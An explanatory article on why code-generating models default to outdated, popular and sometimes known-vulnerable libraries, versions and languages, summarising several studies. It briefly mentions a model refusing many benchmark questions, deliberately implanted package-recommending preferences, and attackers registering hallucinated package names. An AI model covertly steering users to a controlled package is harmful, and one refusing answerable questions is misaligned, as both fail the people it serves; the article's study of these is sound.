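# Incidental biases in code-generating models: how training data leads them to outdated, popular and insecure choices

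## How a code model comes to name a library and a version

When a request for code leaves details open, the language model fills them in. A request for a script that encrypts a file, for example, leaves open the programming language, the encryption library, the functions to call and the library version to install. The model's selections are its default choices, which tend to be popular and rather old. Such a preference is an incidental bias if nobody intended it and it results from the makeup of the training data or the training process. The bias is often harmless, but it sometimes puts a library with published security holes into a new program.

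*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a Python task calling for the `cryptography` library. The model wrote working code and added the comment `VERSION=41.0.3` beside the line that loads the library. That release exists and installs without an error, but it has seven known vulnerabilities, and a developer who runs the code sees no sign of them. For answers in this format, the researchers asked for a version beside every imported library but did not specify which one, so the model chose 41.0.3 itself.

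### Packages, manifests and pins

`cryptography` is a Python package, a bundle of code that its maintainers publish for others to use. It is a dependency of any program that needs it to run. The maintainers upload each release to a registry, a public store of packages (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript), and a package manager on the developer's machine downloads it from there. `cryptography` is among the most widely used packages. A 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *Python Cryptography package vulnerable to Bleichenbacher timing oracle attack* lists about 292 million downloads in a month and more than 131,000 code repositories that depend on it.

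A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, often `requirements.txt` in Python and `package.json` in JavaScript. An entry can be a version pin, such as `cryptography==41.0.3`, in which case the package manager installs only that release. If the entry gives a range, such as `cryptography>=41.0.3`, the package manager may install a newer release. If the entry gives only the library's name, it installs the newest compatible release.

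Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, call a dependency stale when its declaration does not fetch the latest stable release in the registry. For example, `requests==2.31.0` is stale once 2.34.2 is out, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not. A range can also be stale, as `pandas<3` is, because it excludes pandas 3.0.6.

A stale version number is not necessarily wrong. Developers pin versions so that every machine gets the same code and a maintainer's update cannot suddenly break a working program. But someone has to keep updating the pin, and should read the change notes and security advisories first. A model that supplies the number from memory does so without checking these sources. The number in the model's comment has no effect by itself, but it can cause problems once a developer or a tool copies it into a manifest or an install command.

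### What 41.0.3 stands for

Many projects number their releases roughly according to *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), a convention written by GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner. A version has a major, a minor and a patch number. Maintainers raise the patch number for backward-compatible bug fixes, the minor number for backward-compatible additions, and the major number when a change can break programs written for the earlier release.

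The `cryptography` project numbers its releases slightly differently. Since release 35.0.0, its policy, set out in *API stability*, has been to raise the major number with every feature release, keep the middle number at 0, and use the last number for small fixes, including security fixes. So 41.0.3 is the third set of fixes to feature release 41.

Individual functions also go out of date. Maintainers who want to remove one usually deprecate it first, which means they advise against it in the documentation but leave it working until they remove it in a later release. Semantic Versioning requires at least one minor release that marks the function as deprecated before the major release that drops it. `cryptography` normally gives longer notice. A function that works without warnings in release 41 could produce them in 42 and 43 and be gone in 44. Code that calls a deprecated API (the set of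 functions a library offers to other programs) can therefore work when it is written and fail after an upgrade two years later.

Under the specification, maintainers must also not change a version's contents after releasing it, and any correction needs a new version number. This matters for security because version 41.0.3 will always contain the flaws it was released with, even as people discover more of them.

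Kehrer's *PyCA cryptography 41.0.3 released* (2023) announced version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library on 1 August 2023. Its ready-built packages included version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, an encryption library. About two hours later, OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, published *GHSA-jm77-qphf-c4w8* (2023), which lists releases 0.8 to 41.0.2 as containing a vulnerable OpenSSL, so 41.0.3 was the version to use that evening. The next day Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes dependency updates, suggested the upgrade to one project in *Bump cryptography from 41.0.2 to 41.0.3 in /requirements* (GitHub, 2023), and the project accepted it. Nobody can say which files a given model learned the version number from, but it got into public code through edits like this one, which were made for good security reasons at the time.

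That advice was out of date seven weeks later, when OSV's *GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9* (2023) was published on 21 September. It lists 41.0.3 among the affected releases and 41.0.4 as the fix, again because of the bundled OpenSSL.

More advisories followed, this time with CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2023-50782, published in February 2024, affects every release below 42.0.0 and may let an attacker decrypt captured traffic from certain servers. OSV's *CVE-2024-26130* (2024), from the same month, describes a bug that crashes the program in releases from 38.0.0 until the fix in 42.0.4. In February 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26007* (2026) reported a flaw in every release before 46.0.5. A known-vulnerable version is a release affected by at least one published vulnerability, so the label needs a date. Based on these advisories, 41.0.3 became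 known-vulnerable in September 2023.

Severity ratings also need care, because they can differ between sources. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. OSV's *GHSA-3ww4-gg4f-jr7f* (2024) gives CVE-2023-50782 a score of 7.5 under version 3.1 of the scale and 8.7 under version 4.0, both High. The official catalogue record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-50782* (2024), also includes a rating of Moderate from the software company Red Hat. The September 2023 advisory is rated Low and has no CVE number of its own, so a count of CVEs would miss it.

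These ratings do not take into account the program that uses the library. The crash in CVE-2024-26130 happens only if a program calls a particular function for saving keys and certificates, with a certificate that does not match the key and a certain option set. A script that only encrypts a file cannot trigger it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the presence of a CVE as an upper bound on what an attacker could exploit. Seven CVEs are a strong reason to pick another release, even though a given program may not be exposed to all of them.

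### Writing a version number from memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software that runs it selects one. A version number takes several steps. If the tokens happen to split at the dots, the probability of the whole number after `cryptography==` is a product:

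P(41.0.3 | text so far) = P(41 | text so far) × P(.0 | text so far, 41) × P(.3 | text so far, 41.0)

Those probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal weights so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it public code. If 41 often comes after `cryptography==` in that text, 41 gets a high probability. Developers then post-train the model on sample answers, on ratings of its own answers and, for code, on whether its programs pass their tests. Post-training can shift the model's preferences, but if a test only checks whether the code runs, using a newer release earns no extra credit, and a version number in a comment does not affect the result at all.

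The model predicts the version number from what usually appears in that position, without querying PyPI or a vulnerability database. Two kinds of mistake that Wang and colleagues found clearly show this.

A package hallucination is a package name or version that a model produces but the registry does not contain. For example, several models wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, for a popular image-processing package, but PyPI has no such release. The real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. The models probably took the number from the underlying OpenCV project, which does call its own release 4.8.0. A lookup on PyPI would have exposed the error.

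Models also make the opposite mistake, naming versions released after their training data ends. Six models named numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, although their knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data is said to end, fall between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues infer that the models continued the pattern of earlier version numbers and happened to match a later release. This inference depends on the cutoff dates, and for four of the six models the researchers got the date by asking the model, which is a weak source. Llama 4 Scout is stronger evidence because it came out on 5 April 2025, so its training data can hardly have included a numpy release from that same month.

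The training cutoff explains only part of why models name old versions, although a model cannot recall a release that appeared after its training data ends. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study, has a cutoff of August 2025. If it had written 41.0.3, the version lag (the time from the named version's release to the cutoff) would have been two years, and both CVEs from February 2024 would have been public for about eighteen months before the cutoff. Lags of this size are common, with medians for the ten models ranging from 9 to 31 months.

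When a command names no version, as in `npm install react`, the package manager looks up the latest release in the registry and records it in the manifest. `npm install react@19.3.1` installs that exact version even if a newer one exists. A coding agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools for editing files and executing commands, can run either command or write a version directly into the manifest. The same model can therefore give a current version or a stale one, depending on whether it runs a lookup or writes from memory.

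### Language, library, function, version

By the time a model writes 41.0.3 it has usually settled three other things, and a poor choice costs something different at each level.

The choice of language comes first and limits the later choices, since Python code draws its packages from PyPI and a Rust program cannot simply import them. A bad choice of language typically makes the program slower. Plain Python does heavy calculation far more slowly than a compiled language such as C++ or Rust, which matters a great deal in a physics simulation but not in a script that renames files. The language is also the hardest choice to reverse, because changing it means rewriting the program, but a developer can hardly overlook it.

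A poor choice of library mostly causes maintenance problems. Two packages may do the same job equally well today, but if one is no longer maintained, its bugs stay unfixed and a project that uses it will sooner or later have to switch to the other. An invented package name is a more immediate danger. Sharma and colleagues give the example of `numpyfast`, a plausible name for which no package exists on PyPI. An attacker can register such a name, publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it.

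When a model chooses a bad function, the program tends to stop with an error because the maintainers have since removed or renamed that function. Some functions are worse because they still work but are unsafe, such as one that hashes passwords with an obsolete algorithm, so no error reveals the problem.

The choice of version alone can expose a program to attack, even if every line of code around a pin such as `cryptography==41.0.3` is correct. Old versions can also fail to install. Some packages need the `distutils` module for installation, but Python removed it in version 3.12, so installing them on a current Python fails. A model can also call a function that exists only in a newer release while pinning an older one, so the code does not run even though the call and the pin each look reasonable.

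Changing a version takes one line, though the rest of the code may then need work. It is harder to notice that the version needs changing. Developers who accept a generated snippet also accept its version numbers, and Wang and colleagues remark that they often do so without realising there was a choice.

An implanted behaviour is a preference that someone put into a model on purpose, for instance by training it to recommend a package that the trainer controls. An incidental bias can produce the same line in a manifest without anyone intending it, so a reader cannot tell from the line alone which of the two caused it.

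## Why old and popular choices dominate what the model learned

Old releases appear in a model's training data more often than new ones because hardly anyone deletes public code. When a library has a new release, the tutorials, forum answers and projects written for the previous one stay online. Some developers update their projects, but many projects are finished or abandoned, and their manifests keep the old version number.

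Copying adds to the dominance of older code. Anyone on GitHub can copy a whole public project to their own account, which is called forking, and developers also paste single files into other projects. A file that has been online for four years has had more time to be copied than one written for last month's release.

Popular libraries benefit in the same way. If thousands of projects import a library, its name appears in thousands of files, and the model becomes more likely to write that name when a prompt leaves the choice open. A new replacement appears in no files at first, even if it is the better library.

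### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose developers publish 100 new files a month that name a version of a library. Each file names the release current at the time, and nobody edits or deletes it afterwards. Release A is current for 18 months, B for the next 30, and C for the last 6 months before the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Release | Age at the cutoff | Files | Share of files | Share of answers at temperature 0.5 |
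|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 months | 1,800 | 33% | 26% |
| B | 36 months | 3,000 | 56% | 71% |
| C | 6 months | 600 | 11% | 3% |

Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the shares in the fourth column. Developers train the model to lower its loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If q is a release's share of the files and p is the probability that the model gives it, the average loss is

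L = −(q_A ln p_A + q_B ln p_B + q_C ln p_C)

and it is smallest when each p equals the corresponding q. In the example that minimum is about 0.94. A model that gave 98% to C, the release most developers would want, and 1% each to A and B would have a loss of about 4.10. So pretraining works against a model that always names the newest release, because most of the files name something else.

The last column depends on how the software selects a token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest options:

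P_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the model's probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which squares the ratios between the probabilities. B is five times as likely as C before this step and twenty-five times as likely after it. As T approaches zero, the software picks B every time.

The model's most likely answer therefore has a version lag of 36 months, even though its training data runs up to the cutoff and includes 600 files that name C. The average lag across all answers is about 39 months at T = 1 and 40 months at T = 0.5. Two developers who ask the model the same question get the same release 43% of the time at T = 1 and 58% at T = 0.5. Across thousands of users, most new projects end up with one release that happened to stay current for a long time.

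B ranks first because it was current the longest, and A ranks second even though it is older. The frequency mechanism favours old releases only to the extent that text about them had more time to accumulate.

B still has the largest share when the assumptions change. If each file also gains one copy for every two years it is online, the shares of A, B and C become 45%, 49% and 6%, so copying cuts C's share by almost half. If there are no copies but the number of new files doubles every 18 months, the shares are 14%, 62% and 24%. C's share is much larger in this case because more people are writing code by the time it comes out. In practice, many developers also go on using B for a while after C appears, which would reduce C's share.

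The example leaves out the rest of the prompt. If the surrounding code already uses a function that only version C has, a good model should shift its prediction towards C. The example also treats the version as a single choice, whereas a real version number takes several tokens and the software applies the temperature at each one. Because the numbers are invented, the example cannot explain the size of any real lag, such as those Wang and colleagues measured.

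### Old files in a public training set

When a dataset is public, researchers can check the first step, that old files stay in the training data. BigCode, an open research collaboration, built one such dataset, The Stack v2, for training code models. It has more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive of the edit histories of nearly all public projects.

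The researchers examined 583 million distinct file versions in the full dataset and 87 million in a smaller edition, from which BigCode had removed near-duplicates and lower-quality files. They looked up each version's hash, a short code computed from its contents, in the archive to see whether any project had later changed that exact file.

In a random sample of 1 in 128 file versions, 17.3% of those in the full dataset and 10.2% of those in the smaller edition had been replaced by a newer version in at least one project. The median date of these replacements was June 2020, and the dataset dates from 2024, so most of the newer versions had been available for years.

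Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched the notes that developers attach to their edits for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". By this count, bug fixes replaced 17.3% of the outdated file versions in the full dataset (coincidentally the same figure as above) and 14.4% in the smaller edition. The method is rough. When the researchers read 20 of these edits, 3 were not clearly bug fixes.

They found security fixes by searching the same notes for CVE numbers. In the full dataset, 2.36% of the fixed files had such a fix, or roughly 0.07% of all files. For the smaller edition, they counted every case and found 19,944 file versions with a known vulnerability that a later edit had fixed, or about one file in 4,400. These covered 6,947 different CVEs. The search misses any fix whose author did not mention the CVE number, so the true figure is probably higher.

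These counts are only indirect evidence about library versions. A project may replace a file for reasons unrelated to its dependencies, and a file that nobody ever replaced may name a very old release. Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that 58% of the file versions in the full dataset were the first version of a file and never changed afterwards. This result matters more for version numbers, because any version number in such a file is still the one its author first wrote. Jahanshahi and Mockus take the lack of changes as a sign that hardly anyone used the code, though they call this an inference.

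Copying need not multiply old code in training. At least 15% of the file versions in the full dataset occur in more than one project, but the researchers' list contains each version only once. Likewise, if a developer removes exact copies before training, a file copied into a thousand forks counts only once. Copies with small changes are harder to remove.

Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that models reproduce flaws in their training data. They say that direct evidence for this is lacking, and they did not test any model.

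### The stated cutoff and the effective one

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested which version of a text a model has learned best when its training data contains several. They used encyclopedia and news text rather than code.

They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

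perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(token n | preceding tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and a lower perplexity means a better prediction. The researchers call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

RedPajama, an open replica of Meta's LLaMA model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. Its developers had included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, almost four years later. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

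A model's training text can be much older than the date it was collected, for two reasons. First, web crawls, which supply much of this text, collect whatever is online at the time, including old copies. A 2023 crawl contains many Wikipedia pages as they stood years earlier, some as far back as 2016. Second, deduplication software misses many copies. In one dataset, two documents that differed only in their spacing both survived. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded the Wikipedia site, but the text still came in through copies on other sites, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff around January 2020.

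Three models trained on the Pile, an older public dataset, behaved differently. Their effective cutoff was exactly March 2020, the date of a Wikipedia copy that the dataset's makers had included and repeated three times. Pythia is one of these models, and its developers also trained a version after removing duplicates from the data, including the deliberate repeats. That version had an earlier effective cutoff. This is good evidence for the frequency mechanism, because the two Pythia versions differ mainly in how often the newest text appeared in their training data. It also shows that developers can deliberately move the effective cutoff.

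The result for news articles was less worrying. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, as the stated date would suggest. A news article usually exists in one version, so old copies do not compete with a newer text. Manifests are more like Wikipedia pages, since people keep changing the version numbers in them. This suggests a similar pull towards old versions in code, but that is an extrapolation.

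In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a method that also works on commercial models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

The stated cutoff for xAI's Grok-4 matched the results well, as its answers stayed good until late 2024. For OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, the drop in answer quality came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the researchers list. When they asked this model for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, so such answers can be years off. Llama 4 Scout's answer matched its developer's date of August 2024, but its last drop came in March 2024.

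The average grade of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model mostly on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material. Other explanations are possible. The model refused to answer 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second, and a refusal earns no points even if the model could have answered correctly. At least twelve models from nine developers also had their first drop in February 2023. They may share web data that thins out at that point, or the questions may get harder.

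Some developers now publish two cutoff dates for a model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a "training data cutoff", when the training data ends, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives August and May 2025. Its *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026.

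A reliable cutoff helps with questions about events, but a developer can't use it to predict which library release the model will name. In the worked example, B is still the most likely answer even though the data is complete up to the last day.

### A model trained on one version of Java

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so it helps to look at an experiment in which the researchers chose the training code. In *On the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Code Completion Across Programming Language Versions*, Ciniselli, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2024) trained a small completion model on Java 8 code and tested it on nine versions of the language, from Java 2 (1998) to Java 17 (2021).

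The code came from 784 GitHub projects that state their Java version and compile without errors. Java 8, released in 2014, made up 77% of the roughly one million methods (Java's term for functions) collected. All later versions together made up 6%, and Java 17 made up less than half a percent. The researchers took the code from each project's latest release or the one before it, so old releases don't explain Java 8's large share. Many active projects had stayed on Java 8. Developers can keep writing new files in a version long after its successor appears, a possibility the worked example left out for simplicity.

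The model was CodeT5, which its developers had pretrained on code in several languages, including various versions of Java. To know exactly what was in the training data, Ciniselli and colleagues also trained a copy from scratch on only Java 8 code. They removed parts of each test method and asked the model to fill them in. The easiest task was to supply the last few tokens of a statement, a harder one was to supply a condition, and the hardest was to supply a whole block of up to three statements. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly. The test sets for the different versions had similar method lengths and amounts of missing code.

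Both models did best on Java 8 and worse on both older and newer versions. For the copy trained from scratch, the odds of an exact match were 1.8 to 3.1 times as high on Java 8 as on Java 17, depending on the task, and 3.7 to 13.7 times as high as on Java 2. The drop on older versions rules out the simple explanation that newer code is harder to complete.

Functions added after Java 8, such as `List.of` in Java 9, explain little of the drop in the model's scores. The model did mostly score lower on test items that used new functions, except on Java 16, but those items made up less than 1% of the test sets, or 43 items per set on average. Even failing every one of them would explain only about one percentage point, while the researchers put the differences between versions at 11% to 37%. The rest must come from other changes, such as those in syntax or in the way people write Java.

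Part of the model's advantage on Java 8 may come from which projects the test methods were taken from. Ciniselli and colleagues set aside the Java 8 test methods from the same pool as the training methods, so the model had usually seen other code from the same project. The methods for other versions came from other projects. Programmers repeat themselves within a project, which would help the model on Java 8 for reasons that have little to do with the language version.

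The researchers then changed the training data and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence than comparing versions. They trained the Java 8 model a little further on code from one other version at a time. For Java 17, the model improved significantly on all three tasks with only 915 additional methods. On Java 2, exact matches for whole blocks rose from 3% to 33%. Gains averaged 11% across the other versions, while the models lost about 4% on Java 8. The additional methods again came from the same projects as the test methods, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with a project.

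The experiment shows that the mix of Java versions in the training code has a causal effect on how well a model predicts code for each version. It did not test which version a model chooses by default, because the model always had surrounding code to go by and was never asked to pick a version. CodeT5 is also tiny by current standards, and a large model that has seen plenty of code for every Java version would probably show smaller differences.

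### What nobody outside the companies can count

None of this evidence covers the training data of the large commercial models. In *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) complained that OpenAI had not published the training data for Codex, the model that then powered GitHub's Copilot assistant. Little has changed since. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. It says it filters the data and removes duplicates, but it doesn't give the proportions of the mix.

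An outsider therefore cannot count how often `cryptography==41.0.3` appears in such a model's training data. Researchers have found that outdated files remain in a large public dataset, that repeated old text shifts what a model predicts best, and that a model trained on one language version does worse on others. It is only a reasonable guess that commercial datasets contain similar proportions of outdated material and that these proportions determine the version numbers in a model's answers. A direct test would count the version numbers in an open dataset and compare them with the default choices of a model trained on it. Researchers have done something close to this for insecure code, tracing a path-traversal flaw from public code to model output.

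### What post-training could change

Post-training could strengthen these defaults or weaken them, and most of what follows is conjecture. One common method rewards the model for high-scoring answers, minus a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If r_i is the score for answer i and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

P_new(i) = P_old(i) × e^(r_i/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores do not depend on the version, the pretrained proportions survive unchanged. In the worked example, a score for B that is higher by just β would raise its probability from 56% to 77%. C could catch up with B if it scored about 1.6β more, since it starts out five times less likely and ln 5 is about 1.6.

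Automatic tests could easily give B that advantage. Developers run a model's code on a test machine with particular library releases installed. If they set the machine up while B was current and never updated it, code that uses C's new functions crashes and scores zero. The machine's age then acts almost like a second cutoff. Human ratings could have a similar effect if raters prefer libraries they know or mark an answer down because it fails on their own computers.

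Post-training could also contribute to the preference for Python that researchers have measured. If most of the practice problems and benchmarks are in Python, the model receives most of its rewards for writing Python, and developers notice improvements in Python first. The amount of Python in the pretraining data could contribute too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after post-training.

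Developers could also use post-training to correct the bias, by keeping the test machines up to date or giving a lower score to code that calls deprecated functions. The Java experiment suggests that fairly little additional training can change a model's behavior a good deal. The correction would not last, though, because new releases keep appearing after training ends.

### Model-written code as training data

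Developers publish some of the code that models write for them, and later web crawls collect it. If that code specifies old releases, it adds more examples of them to the next model's training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus warn of the same loop for bugs and vulnerabilities. They cite GitHub's 2023 claim that Copilot was behind an average of 46% of a developer's code, but do not measure how much model-written code gets into training data. The 46% figure is also GitHub's claim about its own product.

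The worked example suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose C stays current for another 18 months and people keep publishing 100 files a month that name it. If none of the training code is model-written, the shares for the next training run are 25% for A, 42% for B and 33% for C. At a temperature of 0.5, the next model names C in 32% of its answers.

Now suppose the first model adds another 100 files a month, with versions in the proportions it produces at temperature 0.5. B then makes up 48% of the training data and C makes up 27%, and the next model names C in only 20% of its answers. C still becomes more common, but more slowly, because the first model keeps adding files for a release that people have stopped using.

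According to Anthropic's description of its training data, models learn not only from public code but also from text that other models wrote for training. That text could repeat old version numbers, or its makers could check the numbers against a package registry first. The description does not cover this.

The loop can also favour new versions. If the first model worked as a coding agent and looked up the latest release before writing each file, all 1,800 of its files would name C. C would then make up 47% of the next training set, and the next model would name it in 59% of its answers even without a lookup.

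## What models pick when the prompt leaves the choice open

Researchers can measure a model's default choices without seeing its training data by leaving the library or language out of the prompt and counting which ones the model uses. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, did this with eight models from six developers. They kept the default settings and added no background instructions, so the answers reflect the model itself rather than a product built around it.

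### Libraries

For the main library test, Twist and colleagues used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with reference solutions. They excluded every task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. The prompt required at least one external library but did not specify which, and each model answered every task three times.

All eight models used the same three packages most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tabular data and Matplotlib for charts. Many of the tasks call for such packages, but the models also used them where the reference solution did not. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution lacks NumPy, at least one of the 24 answers imported it. Individual models imported it on 76 to 165 of those tasks (25% to 54%).

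A reference solution is only one way to solve a task, so importing NumPy is not necessarily a mistake. The instruction to use an external library could also have inflated the numbers, so Twist and colleagues varied the prompt for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder. Both imported external libraries about as often whether the prompt required one, allowed one or didn't mention them. They imported clearly less only when told to use Python's standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary, and even then they chose from the same familiar set.

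Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks, about as many as the 34 used in the reference solutions to the same tasks. Twist and colleagues see the models' range as a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python packages had passed 100,000 downloads by their July 2025 count.

The open-ended requests are better evidence. Twist and colleagues asked each model for the initial code of five projects (a database, a deep-learning program, a distributed computing project, a web scraper and a web server) and collected 100 answers per project. Every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its database answers. For the web server, an average of 88% of answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a competitor from 2018. Five models always used Flask, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%.

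Twist and colleagues compared how often the models used each library with its growth in GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, to see which libraries the models overlook. Polars, a 2020 library that does much the same job as pandas, was gaining stars twice as fast. The models used pandas for 58% of the benchmark tasks and never used Polars. Stars show interest more than use, and the researchers call them an imperfect measure.

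Models sometimes favor a library that is neither the oldest nor the most popular. For distributed computing, they used Dask (2015) in 52% of answers, Ray (2016) in 16% and Celery (2009) in 0.4%, although Ray and Celery both have more GitHub stars than Dask. Dask works closely with NumPy and pandas, so the models' tendency to write data-science code may have led them to choose it, but nobody has tested this.

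### Languages

In a second experiment, Twist and colleagues asked eight models to solve short tasks from six public collections without naming a programming language. Each model used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks. The models used Python less often on AixBench, a collection whose task descriptions come from comments in Java code. There, the two Claude models used Java more often than Python, and the other six used Python for 62% to 78% of the tasks. A task description can therefore affect which language a model chooses even when it doesn't name one.

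Python is a sensible choice for a short exercise. The researchers therefore also described five projects that they consider poorly suited to it: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a graphical application for several operating systems, a low-latency trading platform, a library that runs tasks in parallel, and a command-line program for system-level work. Across the 40 combinations of eight models and five projects, Python was the most used language in 23 and JavaScript in 8. Seven of the eight models used Python most for the trading platform. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust, which is designed to prevent memory errors.

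The researchers judged "poor fit" from the general properties of the languages, without running or timing the programs. A first draft in Python can also make sense even if the finished product will need another language, though this argument is weaker for the trading platform because the prompt asked for low latency.

### Advice that the models do not follow

The models can often name a better language when asked. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same project descriptions. In 33 of the 40 cases, the top recommendation differed from the language the model had used most.

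For libraries, the researchers compared the whole recommended order with the order of actual use. They used Kendall's τ_b, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs of libraries that are in the same order in both lists, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ count the pairs that are tied in only one of the lists. Only 9 of the 40 correlations were statistically significant, which makes the models look more inconsistent than they are. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and then used it almost every time. None of the correlations for that project was significant, because the answers contained hardly any other libraries to rank. The comparison of top choices for languages doesn't have this problem.

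The mismatch is clearest in GPT-4o-mini, which ranked C++ first for the trading platform and Python fifth, but wrote Python in all 100 answers. When the researchers prompted it to list the best languages first and then choose from its list, it wrote C++ in all 100.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder each received three prompts of this kind. The most used language matched the top recommendation in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for the same models with the original prompt. Rust, which was absent from the main test, appeared in up to 61% of GPT-4o-mini's answers for the parallel-processing library, so its absence depended on the wording of the request.

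The model therefore had the knowledge but did not use it when simply asked for code. A likely reason is that the two requests resemble different kinds of training text. "List the best languages" looks like the start of an article comparing languages, while "write the initial code" looks like the start of a programming answer, which is often in Python. Once the model has written a ranking, it predicts the following tokens partly from that ranking. This explanation is conjecture, and Twist and colleagues say their results do not point to a specific internal failure.

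A model's advice in one conversation is therefore a poor guide to the code it will write in another. Asking for the comparison and the code in the same prompt works better. Many newer models write out reasoning before every answer, which may have a similar effect, but the study included no such models.

### Where the Python preference comes from

Twist and colleagues argue that the amount of Python on GitHub cannot explain how often models choose it. Python had the most contributors there only in 2024 and was not historically the most used language, so an even sample of GitHub should produce a more balanced mix of languages. They conclude that model developers probably favour Python when they select training data, or encourage it in post-training.

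Alternatively, Python may simply be the most common of many languages in the data, and a low temperature may exaggerate its lead, as it did for release B in the worked example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Python had a probability of 30% and seven other languages had 10% each. At temperatures of 0.7 and 0.6, the defaults of the four downloadable models in the study, Python's share would rise to 41% and 47%, still far below 90%.

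The other four models ran at a temperature of 1, which has no such effect, and they still used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks. Temperature also had little effect on the choice of language for the projects. GPT-4o-mini wrote the parallel-processing library in Python in 99% of answers at a temperature of 0 and in 97% at 1.5. The preference for Python must already be in the model's probabilities.

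A model could choose Python more often than Python's share of GitHub would suggest even if its developers didn't favour the language. That share is an average over every kind of program, whereas the model predicts a language for one request. If most public answers to short exercises are in Python, a model trained on an even sample of public code would also answer such exercises mostly in Python. The AixBench results support this explanation, since models answered in Java much more often when the descriptions came from Java code. The explanation is less convincing for trading platforms, because public code for those is presumably not 90% Python.

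Post-training could produce an effect of this size. Under the reward formula in the previous section, Python would rise from 30% to 95% if its answers scored about 3.8β higher than the rest, where β is the strength of the penalty. But Twist and colleagues tested only finished models, so they cannot tell how much each stage of training contributes.

The newest model they tested dates from November 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to models released in 2026. They predict that later models will behave similarly unless developers change how they train and test them.

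### Cloud services and unrequested replacements

Some defaults also determine which company gets paid. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied the providers whose services appear in generated code, from cloud platforms to open-source libraries. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of program, such as speech recognition and payment processing, and gave them to seven models from 2024 or earlier.

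When the prompt contained no code, the answers usually concentrated on a few providers. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality:

GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i)

Here n is the number of providers and x_i is the number of answers that use provider i, with providers sorted from least to most used. The index is 0 if all providers are used equally and (n − 1)/n if only one is used. The median index was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers. In the 15 kinds of program for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have suitable services, most models favoured Amazon, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 favoured Google.

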